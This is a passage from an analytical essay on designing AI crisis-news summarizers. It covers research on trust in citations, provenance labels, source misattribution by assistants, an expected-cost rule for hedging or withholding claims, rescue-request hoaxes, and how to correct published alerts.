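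In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, about 4 percent of all respondents said they always or often click through from chatbots to news sources, according to the institute's *Our podcast* (2026). Press Gazette reports 42 percent from the same survey, but that figure covers only people who use chatbots for news, about a tenth of respondents, so the two figures are consistent. Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click links, according to Reeves (2026) in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*.

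In the 2026 Reuters Institute survey, 44 percent of people who clicked through from chatbots said they did so to verify facts and 43 percent to check the source, The Decoder reports. But *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that 72 percent of people who used AI for news in a nine-country survey trusted the answers. Only 21 percent said they used AI because its information was more reliable than what they got elsewhere.

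Links can raise readers' trust in an answer even when the links are invalid. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran an experiment with 4,927 US adults, using answers from Google's AI summaries to nine questions about public affairs. Some participants saw answers with links, some of which were invented, broken or otherwise invalid. Links increased participants' trust in the answers and their willingness to share them, and invalid links had as much effect as valid ones. However, the effect was significant for only three of the nine questions when each was analyzed separately, so links may not raise trust on every subject.

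In a smaller experiment, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people each ask ChatGPT ten questions and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with no citations, one or five. Some participants saw relevant citations, while others saw random ones left over from earlier participants' questions. Citations raised trust, but random ones raised it less than relevant ones, and five citations raised it no more than one did.

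Participants checked the citations on just under 10 percent of answers (193 of 1,976), even though they only had to hold the mouse over a number to see the web address. People who checked random citations rated the answers 7.55 on average, about the same as the 7.73 for answers without citations. Checking may have removed the unearned trust, or the people who checked may have been more skeptical from the start.

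The two experiments may have had different results because the bad links were more obvious in one than in the other. Readers can spot an address about an unrelated subject as soon as they read it, but an invented address can look right. In a crisis, most bad links will be like the invented ones, because they will at least mention the right event.

Li and Aral also told some participants what share of users had found an answer helpful. The figures were random, but participants trusted answers with high figures more than those with low ones. A line such as "5,000 posts report this" could easily have the same effect, so the bridge entry leaves out the number of copies.

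The other feature highlighted parts of an answer in different colors to show the model's confidence in them. This lowered trust even when some of the highlighting was green, which marked high certainty. Color-coding an entry could therefore make readers doubt its well-supported parts too.

Neither experiment involved breaking news, and people in danger might check sources more carefully or not at all. Still, designers should assume that most readers will see only what is on the page, so the summary itself should describe the evidence, as in "Two people at the scene say so; the highway agency has not commented." With only small numbered links, readers who never click learn nothing about the evidence and may find the claim more believable.

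### Labels on photographs

A photograph needs its own provenance because it can be genuine and still have a false caption. The main technical standard for this comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe and the BBC. Cameras and editing software that follow the standard attach a signed record, known as content credentials, to a file. The record can show when and where someone took the picture, what edits followed and whether AI was involved.

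Such a record could have shown that the clip shared as an attack on Tel Aviv was filmed in Sevastopol, and when. But it probably would not have reached the summarizer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that screenshots and most uploads strip the credentials, and concludes that credentials are useful as evidence but that nothing can be inferred from their absence. A label reading "no credentials" would cast doubt on nearly every real photograph from a disaster.

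Credentials that do survive prove less than readers may think. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) points out that C2PA was not designed to determine authenticity, although some of its promoters have implied otherwise. Software can detect tampering with the record and with certain parts of the file, but not necessarily with the whole file. A properly signed photograph of a broken bridge can also show a different bridge from the one named in the post.

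*Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) recommends exploring ways to show credentials from less secure devices without encouraging people to rely on them too much. It notes that there is no guidance yet on how security levels should affect the display.

The implied truth effect that Pennycook and colleagues found for headlines may have a counterpart for pictures. Labeling some pictures as authentic could make unlabeled ones seem fake. That would help readers reject false pictures but also lead them to reject true ones, and most true pictures from a crisis would have no label. This is a guess based on research on headlines, so designers should test it with pictures before relying on it.

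Until then, a narrow label is safer than "verified". For example, "The camera's signed record gives 6:03 pm and Mill Road" states what the software found without indicating whether the caption is true.

### When the source never made the claim

AI systems also credit claims to sources that never made them, as Grok did when it cited CNN for the name of Charlie Kirk's killer. The most useful figures on how often this happens come from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 news questions. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers, or 3,113 including those to local questions.

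The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31 percent of answers. They included missing sources, sources that did not support the text and unverifiable statements about sources. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72 percent of its answers, compared with 24 percent for ChatGPT and 15 percent each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall rate of significant sourcing problems would have been about 18 percent.

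Gemini made incorrect or unverifiable statements about its sources in 54 percent of its answers. In one, it repeatedly credited CBC News, the Canadian broadcaster, but none of its five links led there. The broadcasters had started each question by asking for their own material "where possible", and the EBU and BBC suggest that Gemini may have claimed to follow this request without doing so. A summarizer's builders could cause the same error by telling the model to prefer official sources. The model might then attribute a stranger's claim to police, which is how the false names in Boston and Bend gained credibility.

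Questions about earthquake deaths were among the hardest for the assistants. When asked how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake of March 2025, they gave answers with significant problems 47 percent of the time, not counting problems with sourcing. The Finnish broadcaster Yle noticed that assistants often combined articles published at different times. A display can guard against this by showing a source and time for each death toll.

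In another error, Perplexity found nothing on the Georgian broadcaster's website about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, but wrote that, according to the broadcaster, he had not. A summarizer could similarly report that a highway agency has denied a claim when the agency has not yet commented, so it should store "no comment" and "denied" as different values.

The results are for assistants as they were in mid-2025, when they were already improving. In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with any significant problem fell from 51 to 37 percent in about six months, although Gemini's sourcing hardly changed. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 2025 figures in July of that year, so it is unclear how well newer models would do in the same test.

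False attribution also damages the source. In separate BBC research, 42 percent of UK adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors. A survey described in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) found that the source's name affects how much people believe the AI. A summary that wrongly credits a respected broadcaster therefore gains trust while reducing trust in the broadcaster.

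### Checking a link against its sentence

A program can catch many of these errors before readers see them. The table pairs each check with a failure reported in the EBU and BBC study.

| Check | A failure it would have caught |
|---|---|
| Does the link open? | Several assistants invented plausible addresses, some on the broadcasters' own sites |
| Does it lead to the source named in the sentence? | Gemini credited Radio France but linked to a video from The Telegraph |
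| Is the page recent enough? | Copilot said a bird flu vaccine trial was "underway", citing a BBC article from 2006 |
| Are quoted words on the page? | Perplexity invented a quotation from Birmingham City Council |
| Does the page present the claim as fact? | Gemini used a satirical radio segment as evidence about Musk |
| Does the page support the whole sentence? | Perplexity cited a German news page for a description of Viktor Orbán's rule that was not there |

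Ordinary software can do the first four checks with little help from a language model. The last two require understanding the text. One way to do them is to split the sentence into separate claims and give the model one claim at a time, along with only the linked page. The model then either copies out the passage that supports the claim or reports that there isn't one. The software can search the page for the copied words to catch invented passages.

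The check should compare who did what, when and with how much certainty, because searching for shared words is not enough. ChatGPT wrote that police had reopened a murder investigation after a man's exoneration, but according to the BBC article it cited, they had done so while his appeal was underway. The two versions share most of their words but give the police very different reasons to act. In the bridge example, a page reporting that the agency is inspecting a crack does not support "the agency says the bridge has collapsed".

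The toolkit that the EBU and BBC published with the study sorts these errors into types, which a designer could use to build test cases. The designer should also test the checker on sentences and pages that people have already matched by hand. The test set should include some pairs that almost match, since a model is most likely to accept those by mistake.

Choosing the source before writing the sentence is better still. A summarizer that writes each sentence from a stored claim already has the posts that claim came from and can attach them. Ding and colleagues instead found their "relevant" citations afterwards, by searching Google for ChatGPT's finished answer and attaching the top results. Such pages may be about the right subject without supporting the answer, and the answer did not come from them.

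None of these checks can show whether the source is right, and the fake article about Edward Crabtree would have passed most of them. A checked link shows only that the summary reports its source accurately, so the label beside it should not imply that the claim is true.

### How a display can mislead or do harm

A long list of links can make one source look like many. The local radio story, the driver's post and 900 pasted copies could fill a page with apparent agreement about the bridge. AI assistants also add links they haven't used. Asked about the Gulf of Mexico's new name, Perplexity listed nine articles from the Belgian broadcaster VRT but referred to only three. The others included a report on a mumps outbreak in 2012. The display should show one link for each independent source, with the copies collapsed under it. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, people trusted answers with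 five citations no more than answers with one, so a shorter list may not reduce readers' trust.

A link to a false story brings it readers and, on some sites, money. If 1 percent of ten million readers click, the hoax gets 100,000 visits. Assistants sometimes fail to detect that a site is unreliable. ChatGPT and Copilot, for example, both cited a Czech website that the country's military intelligence service had identified as spreading Russian disinformation. When a display has to mention a doubtful source, it can describe the source in words and link to the evidence against it. Researchers and journalists may still need the original, and an archived copy lets them read it without sending its owner any visitors.

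Witnesses face a more serious risk. After the Bondi attack, strangers accused a wounded survivor of being an actor. A display that linked to his account would have shown them where to find him. In the bridge entry, "from her window" and the time of the post could likewise lead people to the resident's home. That version is suitable for emergency responders, who may need to call her. The public version should say "a resident nearby" and leave out her name, account and picture unless she agrees to their use.

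Hiding a witness's identity makes the claim harder to check and could let a dishonest publisher invent witnesses. As a compromise, the publisher can keep the full record and let an outside auditor inspect a sample. It can still state in the public entry what it has checked, such as that the photograph shows the Mill Road bridge or that somebody has spoken to the resident. Readers lose the chance to investigate for themselves, though few would have done so.

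A phone alert has no room for the full entry, but it can link to it and give the claim, its sources and the best evidence against it in one sentence. An alert about the bridge might read, "Unconfirmed at 6:21 pm: two people say Mill Road bridge is down, but a sensor still counts cars." If the alert has to be shorter, it should leave out the claim rather than the doubt. "Avoid Mill Road bridge while the highway agency checks it" is useful without saying that the bridge has fallen, but the summarizer can send it only if the agency has said it is checking. Otherwise, the alert should say no more than "Avoid Mill Road bridge: reports of damage, unconfirmed."

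## Choosing a treatment for each claim

Withholding a claim does harm mainly when the claim is true, and hedging mainly when it is false. A designer can weigh the two by combining the support level, written here as p, with an estimate of the harm each treatment would do in either case:

expected cost = p × (cost if true) + (1 − p) × (cost if false)

The program calculates this for every treatment and chooses the one with the lowest value. The costs can be in any unit, as long as they all use the same one.

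### A flooded road and a suspect's name

Suppose some posts say that floodwater has cut a road, and others name a suspect in an attack. The program puts each claim at 30 percent. All the costs here are invented:

| Claim and treatment | Cost if true | Cost if false | Expected cost at p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded road, withhold | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| Flooded road, hedge | 10 | 15 | 13.5 |
| Named suspect, withhold | 5 | 0 | 1.5 |
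| Named suspect, hedge | 1 | 200 | 140.3 |

Withholding a true flood report has a harm score of 100 because somebody may drive into the water. Hedging it scores 10 because some drivers will ignore a warning that sounds unsure. If the report is false and the road is open, hedging scores 15 because it causes needless detours. When a claim names a suspect, the public loses little by waiting for a true name, but publishing a false one can ruin an innocent person's life.

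Hedging the flood report has a lower expected loss than omitting it when 10p + 15(1 − p) is less than 100p, which is true when p exceeds 15/105, or about 0.14. For naming the suspect, p has to exceed 200/204, or about 0.98. If p is 30 percent for both claims, the program should report the flood with a hedge and leave out the suspect's name.

Doubling every cost leaves these thresholds unchanged. Doubling just one moves them as follows:

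| Cost that doubles | Threshold for the road | Threshold for the suspect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 98.0% |
| Withholding a true claim | 7% | 95.7% |
| Hedging a true claim | 16% | 98.5% |
| Hedging a false claim | 25% | 99.0% |

Even if a designer misjudged any one of these harms by a factor of two, they would still hedge a flood report that was 30 percent likely to be true and withhold a name that was 90 percent likely to be correct.

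The formula also applies to waiting. Suppose a call to the highway agency would settle the matter in ten minutes. The harm from waiting might be 25 if the road is flooded, because some drivers would reach the water in the meantime, and zero if it is open. Waiting is then better than withholding at any support level, and better than hedging when support is below 50 percent. But the program could also publish the hedged claim first, make the call, and withdraw the claim if it proves false. If that reduces the harm from hedging a false claim from 15 to 5, waiting is better than hedging only when support is below 25 percent.

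A summary that shows a claim's sources usually hedges the claim too, so a designer can assess the two treatments together. Showing the sources may reduce the harm of a false claim for the few readers who look at them, but it does harm if it exposes a witness.

### Defaults for six kinds of claim

Nobody has time during an attack to estimate the harm from mishandling each claim, so designers can estimate it beforehand for each kind of claim and use the results to set defaults. Responders need separate defaults because they can check a claim before acting on it, which makes a false one less harmful.

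| Kind of claim | Default for the public | Default for responders | What would change the default | Real case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate hazard | Hedge at once and suggest a safe action | Show at once with sources | An instrument reading, or a suggested action that is itself dangerous | Escaped lion, Kumamoto, 2016 (false) |
| Rescue request | Withhold the address and explain how to reach emergency services | Show at once with sources | Contact with the person, a nonexistent address or copied wording | Fake calls for help, Noto, 2024 |
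| Casualty count | Wait for a hospital or agency, then give a range and a time | Hedge, as a range | A second body that counted separately | 800 bodies in a car park, Valencia, 2024 (false) |
| Cause or motive | Withhold and say that the cause is unknown | Withhold unless it affects safety | Investigators' findings, or a cause people can protect themselves from, such as a gas leak | Ship blamed for an earthquake, Japan (false) |
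| Named person | Withhold | Pass to police only | An official statement that the program has opened and read | Suspect's name, Southport, 2024 (false) |
| Ethnic or religious group | Withhold | Pass to police only | An official statement, or a threat to the group, which is an immediate hazard | Rumors about Koreans, Japan, 1923 |

False hazard warnings do little harm only if the action they prompt is harmless. *Disaster and Disinformation*, a review of a book by the journalist Hori Jun, describes a photograph of a lion on a street corner, posted about half an hour after the first of the 2016 Kumamoto earthquakes. The caption said the lion had escaped from the city zoo. People shared the post more than 20,000 times within an hour, and one user wrote that they were too terrified to evacuate. If a false warning keeps people inside damaged buildings, its harm might be rated 200 instead of 15.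 With the other flood ratings unchanged, the threshold for hedging would rise from 14 to 69 percent.

The earthquake had also knocked the zoo's website offline, so the lack of a denial there meant little. Other hazard claims are easier to check. After an earthquake off Aomori in December 2025, fake news videos on TikTok put the epicenter in Tokyo Bay and reported a record tsunami in Miyagi, according to Adnkronos' *Aomori Quake Disinformation Spreads on Social Media* (2025). Data from seismometers and tide gauges could refute both claims.

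Casualty counts and causes can usually wait because they seldom change what readers should do. *Divergent Emotional Patterns in Disinformation on Social Media* (2025) cites a false claim from the Valencia floods that more than 800 bodies had been found in the Bonaire car park and kept secret. Reporting that number early would have added to the distrust without helping anyone stay safe. Similarly, Adnkronos' *False Info Spreads on Social Media after Japan Quake* describes posts blaming the research ship Chikyu for a magnitude 7.7 earthquake off the Sanriku coast. The ship was working off Hokkaido, and its operator rejected the claim.

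Claims about ethnic or religious groups can do the most harm. After the Great Kantō Earthquake of 1923, panic fed by rumors led to a massacre of Koreans in Japan. But a report that a crowd is heading for a mosque warns the people inside, so the program should treat it as an immediate hazard.

Some claims fit two rows. If posts say that a man in a red coat is shooting people at the station, the program can report the shooting and the place, and leave out the coat unless police issue the description. When it can't split a claim this way, it should pass the claim to a person to decide.

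### Calls for help after the Noto earthquake

Rescue requests show most clearly why the public and responders need different summaries. After an earthquake struck Japan's Noto Peninsula on 1 January 2024, NICT used its disaster summarizer, D-SUMM, to analyze a tenth of the Japanese posts on X. D-SUMM found 1,091 reports seeking rescue in the first 24 hours, and NICT estimated that 104 of them were false, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *2024 White Paper on Information and Communications in Japan* (2024). After the earlier Kumamoto earthquakes, NICT judged only 1 of 573 such reports to be false.

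NICT's checks included searches for nonexistent places and matching text, and it warned that its estimates could be wrong. A copied message can still describe a real emergency if the original was genuine. In *False Information Common in X Posts About Noto Peninsula Earthquake*, an NICT representative attributed the rise to people posting copied or false content to gain views.

If about 90 percent of requests are genuine, responders should look at all of them. Suppose that ignoring a real request does 1,000 units of harm and checking a false one does 20 (both figures are invented). Checking is then worthwhile whenever a request is more than 2 percent likely to be real. But when crews are scarce, a wasted trip may delay another rescue and do far more than 20 units of harm, so the first check should be a phone call or a message to a neighbor.

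Contradictions are a poor reason to discard a request. D-SUMM found that other posts contradicted 254 of the 1,091 requests. A team that ignored all 254 would have ignored at least 150 that NICT did not judge to be false.

Removing copies is a safer way to shorten the list. In a preliminary report for a government study group, Shibuya and Nakazato (2024) found 3,938 suspected copies on X that followed 54 patterns, or about 73 posts per pattern. The suspected copies included posts other than rescue requests. The researchers estimated that people who did not normally use Japanese had posted 92 percent of the suspected copies.

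The public default is stricter because well-meaning readers pass requests on. The Japan Times (2024) reported the arrest of a 25-year-old man from Saitama Prefecture who was suspected of posting about a dozen times that his family was trapped under a collapsed house. According to police sources, he had copied an address in Wajima from a map on his phone. Someone outside the region saw the posts and alerted the city government, but the police who went there found no collapsed house. Checking that the address existed would not have exposed the hoax. If a public summary had shown the address to 100,000 people and 1 percent had called for help, the city would have received 1,000 calls about the same false report.

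Visitors may be especially vulnerable to false reports, perhaps because they have fewer neighbors to ask. In the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Survey Results on Digital Utilization Trends in the 2024 Noto Peninsula Earthquake* (2025), 33 percent of people staying in the area temporarily said uncertain information had caused them damage or inconvenience, compared with about 5 percent of residents.

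The ability to send someone to check a report is a better test of who counts as a responder than official status. *Fighting Disaster Misinformation in Latin America* (2020) reports that after the 2017 earthquake in Mexico, volunteers developed their own ways to check reports, and many people were reluctant to coordinate rescues with a government they distrusted. An organized group that can check reports in person could reasonably receive the responders' version, provided it agrees not to publish addresses.

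### The false name in Southport

ISD's *From rumours to riots* (2024) traced the false name that circulated after the Southport stabbings in July 2024 to a post on X that made four false claims about the attacker. The post gave the name and said that he was on an MI6 watch list, was known to mental health services in Liverpool, and was an asylum seeker who had arrived by boat the year before. The watch list claim was suspicious on its face because MI5, not MI6, is responsible for domestic terrorism. Since all four claims came from one post, a program that detected this error should have treated the other three as less likely to be true.

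The name gained credibility from Channel3 Now, a website that looked like a news outlet. The Independent's *How lies and disinformation about Southport knife attack suspect led to riots* reports that the site's post at 5:51 pm on the day of the attack drew nearly two million views before it was deleted. By 3 pm the next day, more than 18,000 accounts on X had mentioned the name.

Automated features also spread the false name. X listed it as a trending topic, and TikTok suggested it as a search about nine hours after police said it was wrong. Like a summarizer, these features select what people see, and they apparently did so without any check on whether the claim was true. TikTok later told Parliament that it had removed the suggestion on the evening it appeared.

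The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025) reports that false or unfounded claims about the attacker drew 155 million impressions on X in 12 days. The committee concluded that online activity played a key part in driving the riots, though some witnesses warned against blaming social media alone. The impression count measures how far the claims spread, but it can't establish how many people would have rioted without them.

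The suspect example covers only harm to the person named. In Southport, much of the harm fell on Muslims and migrants whom nobody had named. A designer should therefore set the harm from a false name higher than what one person might suffer, which would push the threshold even closer to 100 percent.

The lack of official information probably helped the false name spread, and British police have since changed their approach. The College of Policing's *Forces encouraged to disclose ethnicity and nationality in specific cases* (2025) describes interim guidance that encourages forces to consider releasing a suspect's ethnicity and nationality when they charge someone in a high-profile or sensitive case. The College's *New standards for police communications published* (2026) adds stronger requirements for quick public statements.

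A summarizer can report such statements as soon as police make them, but a charge may come days after an attack.

### Who should set the costs

Under the invented harm scores, failing to warn drivers about a real flood is half as bad as naming the wrong suspect. No data can settle that comparison, so somebody has to make a moral judgment.

People disagree even about simpler judgments. Yao and colleagues gave three trained annotators the same written instructions and two possible answers, and asked whether believing each of several hundred false disaster claims could have high-risk consequences. All three agreed on 82 percent of the hurricane claims and 76 percent of the wildfire claims. The exact figures of 15 and 200 in the two examples are therefore much more precise than the judgments behind them, although the thresholds tolerate fairly large errors.

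Companies may also weigh errors according to their own interests. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, lists preventing serious harm among its goals, along with protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm. Any company that runs a summarizer has a similar interest in protecting itself. Someone the summarizer wrongly names as a killer may sue, while a driver who never received a flood warning probably won't. If the company counts only its own losses, it will withhold too many hazard warnings.

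Emergency services and people from groups that rumors often target should therefore help set the costs. They could start with *Misinformation as a harm* (2023), which draws on interviews with professional fact-checkers and provides worksheets for ranking claims by potential harm. The company should also publish the costs. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that increasingly capable AI needs a clear public framework, and a table of costs would let outsiders challenge particular numbers.

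The consequences also depend on how far a claim is likely to spread. Spiro and Starbird, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, recommend considering a rumor's potential spread together with its potential harm.

Even denying a false claim of a shortage can contribute to panic buying. In early 2020, false claims of a toilet paper shortage circulated in Japan alongside posts denying them. *Corrective Information Does Not Necessarily Curb Social Disruption* (2021) reports that shops ran out although factories had plenty of stock, and that relatively few of the false posts had spread widely. People who believe a denial may still buy extra because they expect others to panic. Designers should therefore not assume that hedging or correcting a claim about a shortage is harmless.

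### When the support level is wrong

An error in p matters most near a threshold. In the Mill Road example, after the sensor reading, the chance of a collapse was 17 percent if the resident saw the bridge fall, but only 3 percent if she inferred it from the driver's photograph. If the harms are the same as for the flooded road, the program should hedge in the first case and withhold in the second. Asking her what she saw would help more with this choice than reading many more posts.

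Whether it is worse to overestimate or underestimate p depends on the claim. For a flood report, underestimating is worse. If the report is 50 percent likely to be true but the program estimates 10 percent, it withholds the report, with an expected loss of 50, when hedging would have reduced that to 12.5. If the report is 10 percent likely to be true but the program estimates 50 percent, it hedges, with an expected loss of 14.5 instead of the 10 from withholding. For a suspect's name, overestimating is worse. If the program estimates 99 percent when the true figure is 70, it hedges the name, with an expected loss of 60.7 instead of 3.5.

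The 98 percent threshold for names is also too fine for most systems to apply. It would take about 200 resolved names to distinguish a program that is right 98 percent of the time from one that is right 95 percent, and a summarizer is likely to take years to process that many. Requiring an official statement is easier to apply and to audit.

### Small claims that add up to a false picture

The program applies the rule to each claim separately, but people read the claims together. Suppose posts report flooding on all ten roads out of a town, and each report is 20 percent likely to be true. By the flood example, the program should hedge all ten. On average only two of the roads would be flooded, but readers who see ten warnings might think the town is cut off, and some who should leave might stay.

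The program therefore needs to estimate the consequences of publishing the whole page as well as each line. It could write, "Posts report floods on ten roads. We expect about two of these reports to be true. Check the highway agency's map before you leave." This gives readers a better idea of the situation than ten separate hedges, if the program's probabilities are calibrated.

In Southport, the small claims supported each other. A summary that left out the name but reported that the attacker was "known to mental health services" and "arrived by boat" would have kept most of the false story. Summarizers should therefore make one decision for all claims about the same person, using the strictest default that applies to any of them.

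### Fixed defaults or a model's judgment

A language model could estimate the harm of each claim as it arrives, without a table of defaults. Yao and colleagues tested this by giving models the same instructions as the human annotators, plus some examples that people had rated. GPT-5.1, a 2025 model, matched the majority of annotators 91 percent of the time on whether people would believe a claim, but only 72 percent of the time on harm. Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, did slightly better on harm, at 76 percent. Asking GPT-5.1 to explain its answers did not help.

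Newer models might do better, but the test was easier than a live crisis, since all the claims had already been judged false. A live summarizer must weigh the harm of a claim that could be true, often while people are trying to influence it. Grok changed its answer about the Bondi hero when a user gave it a fake article. A persuasive post would not have changed a fixed rule against publishing suspects' names without an official statement.

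Fixed defaults fail in situations their designers did not foresee, such as when a false report of a lion keeps people from evacuating. A model might notice that danger. A program that applies fixed defaults also needs a model to sort claims into types, and a sorting mistake can lead it to apply the wrong default. For example, the model might treat "the chemistry teacher who drives the blue van" as a harmless detail when it could identify someone.

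In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values to give its general-purpose models more room for judgment. It reasoned that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, but it kept firm boundaries. A summarizer could similarly combine judgment with fixed rules. The model would sort claims and flag unusual risks, fixed rules would govern names and claims about groups, and a person would approve exceptions. If nobody is on duty, the fixed rules should apply without exception.

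### Being first, right and credible

Emergency communicators have long had to choose between speed and accuracy. *CERC* (2018), a manual from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, tells them to be first, be right, be credible, express empathy, promote action and show respect. It also warns against releasing information late and leaving rumors unanswered.

OpenAI's Model Spec overlaps with this advice. It tells models to express uncertainty, not to lie and to try to prevent imminent harm. The CDC manual likewise says that accurate information can include what is not known and what people are doing to find out. The main difference is that the manual emphasizes speed, noting that the first source people hear from often becomes the one they prefer. A chatbot, by contrast, usually answers someone who has already asked a question.

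The CDC's advice to be first is meant for agencies with their own experts and information. A summarizer that follows it may just spread a stranger's mistake sooner, and people may then keep preferring the source that misled them. Neither document gives a formula for trading speed against accuracy, but the expected-cost rule does. It favors speed for a flood warning and accuracy for a suspect's name.

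A summarizer can often be quick without repeating a rumor. CDC's *CERC in an Infectious Disease Outbreak* advises sharing the available facts even when the cause is unknown. After an explosion, a summary could read, "The fire service confirms an explosion at the Mill Road depot and does not yet know the cause. It asks people nearby to stay indoors and close their windows. Its next update is due at 7:15 pm." The summarizer can publish this within minutes of the fire service's statement, even while people are blaming an employee by name in hundreds of posts.

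## Correcting a summary people have already read

A summarizer that publishes early will sometimes be wrong, and rewriting the summary corrects the error only for people who read it later. X's silent change to its false headline about Jimmy Carter's death did not reach people who had already read the original, and it did not alter copies or screenshots.

On 9 January 2025, Los Angeles County had to correct an emergency alert that people had already read. The county wrote an evacuation warning for people near the Kenneth Fire, but a software failure sent it to nearly 10 million residents. Staff canceled it within 2 minutes and 47 seconds and sent a corrected message 20 minutes later, according to the Office of Congressman Robert Garcia's *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report* (2025). Canceling an alert should stop it from reaching more phones, but it doesn't tell people who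 have already read it that it was wrong. Campus Safety's *False Los Angeles Wildfire Evacuation Warnings Spark Panic* reports that officials also told local television and radio stations about the error. CBS News found that only some residents received the follow-up message.

Phones then kept receiving old alerts for days. In a letter to Congress, Los Angeles County (2025) relayed an early explanation that cell equipment was sending stored messages as its power returned. The Office of Congressman Robert Garcia later blamed network overload, long alert durations and the lack of a unique identifier for each message. A summarizer's alerts should therefore carry a unique identifier, so phones can discard duplicates, and an expiry time, so phones can discard alerts that arrive late. They should also display a time, which the county has since added to its message templates.

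### From first report to correction

The program has to prepare for a correction when it first publishes a claim. It gives the claim a permanent number and saves every wording it publishes, with the times and channels. For alerts, it also keeps a list of the phones that received each one. For the web page, it can store a version number in the reader's browser, so the page can show returning readers what has changed since their last visit. This avoids a central record of who read what, which could put people at risk. The company should delete the list of phones once the event is over and the corrections have gone out.

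The table continues the Mill Road example to its end, with an invented outcome and audience.

| Time | What happens | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| 6:04 pm | A driver posts a photograph of a broken span | Opens a record for the claim |
| 6:10 pm | A resident's account has raised support to 80 percent | Publishes the claim as unconfirmed |
| 6:21 pm | A sensor reading has cut support to 17 percent at most | Rewrites the entry, marks the change and sends a hedged alert to 40,000 phones |
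| 6:48 pm | The highway agency posts that the road bridge is open and that an old footbridge beside it has collapsed | Opens the statement, checks that the account is the agency's and marks the claim false |
| 6:50 pm | | Alerts the same 40,000 phones, puts a notice at the top of the page and sends it to companies that fetched the story |
| 7:30 pm | People are still posting screenshots of the 6:21 alert | Matches them to the closed claim and counts no new support |
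| Next day | | Keeps the notice on the page for returning readers |

The 6:50 pm alert could read: "Highway agency: Mill Road bridge is open. The old footbridge beside it has collapsed. Our 6:21 pm alert said two people had reported the road bridge down."

Drivers who took a detour because of the alert need to know that they can use the bridge, even though the company might object that it has nothing to correct because two people really had reported a collapse. The company can label this notice "Resolved" and keep "Correction" for cases where the summary was wrong, for example because it dropped a hedge or wrongly attributed the claim to police.

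People would start to ignore notices if they got too many, so the program should send one only if readers of the old version would now do something different. The sensor reading at 6:20 made a collapse seem much less likely, but the advice to use another route stayed the same, so marking the change on the page was enough for people who had read the 6:10 version.

The program should check its summary against outside evidence, such as the agency's statement, and not rely on its language model to detect the mistake. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) examined signals inside models that track whether a model treats an answer as true. These signals did not separate the models' right answers from their wrong ones. When the researchers shifted the signal toward "false", the models retracted their answers much more often. A model that has written a false sentence therefore probably won't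 retract it until something from outside changes its estimate of whether the sentence is true.

### Keeping the old claim out

Thousands of posts will still claim that the road bridge is down after the agency has spoken. If the program deletes the claim from its records, the next burst of posts will look like a new event. The program should keep the closed claim and the reason for closing it, and compare new posts with that claim.

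The accounts that spread the claim may well keep posting misleading content after a correction. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compared X accounts whose posts had received a visible Community Note with similar accounts whose notes never became visible. It covered 57,935 such events, counted posts for 28 days before and after each, and found no detectable drop in misleading posts following a correction.

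The summarizer must be able to reopen a closed claim, since the road bridge could really fall at 8 pm. Storing a time with each claim solves most of this problem. A new photograph or a sensor that stops counting cars at 8:02 supports a new claim, while a copy of the 6:04 photograph does not.

The summary can also distort what witnesses remember. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes an experiment by Mattea Sim, Yael Eiger and Tadayoshi Kohno, who used short animated clips of a car hitting a pedestrian. When the researchers asked two consumer AI systems to summarize the clips, 19 of the 20 summaries left out the collision. People who watched the event and then read a summary with a wrong detail tended to remember the event as the summary described it.

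If this also happens in real disasters, a resident who saw the footbridge fall might read the summary and later recall seeing the road bridge fall. Her post would look like a new first-hand report, but it would partly repeat the program's error. First-hand posts from before the summary appeared are more reliable, and the program should give later ones less weight unless they add something that was not in the summary.

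### Why people go on using a retracted claim

People often keep relying on information after they have read that it is false, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In a typical experiment, people read that a waterworks has shut down because a company dumped toxic chemicals, and then read that no evidence incriminates the company. Many still say that the company should take responsibility. A bare retraction typically cuts references to the false information by only about half.

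One explanation is that people build a mental picture of the event and do not fully revise it after the retraction. Removing the chemicals from that picture would leave the dead fish in the water unexplained. Another is that people store both statements but recall the false one more easily. Hey, Schaper and Bayen tested the first explanation with 435 people in *The continued influence effect and situation models* (2026). Journalists or bloggers supplied the original claim and the retraction, and participants learned who the source was either just before each statement or only afterward.

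A retraction from a credible source weakened the false claim's influence, but only if people knew the source before they read the retraction. This supports the first explanation, although Hey and colleagues also found some effects it could not account for. A correction should therefore begin with "Highway agency:" rather than name the agency at the end of the sentence.

The correction should also include what happened instead. Hey and colleagues note that in earlier experiments, false claims continued to influence people less when the retraction included another explanation, though some influence often remained. The collapsed footbridge explains both the photograph and the resident's account. If the correction left it out, readers would not know why two witnesses had reported a falling bridge.

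A summarizer often cannot replace a false suspect's name with the real one, because police have not released it. It must not substitute another rumored name. It can explain how the error arose, for example that someone had invented a police statement in a post, which may give readers some of the benefit of a replacement.

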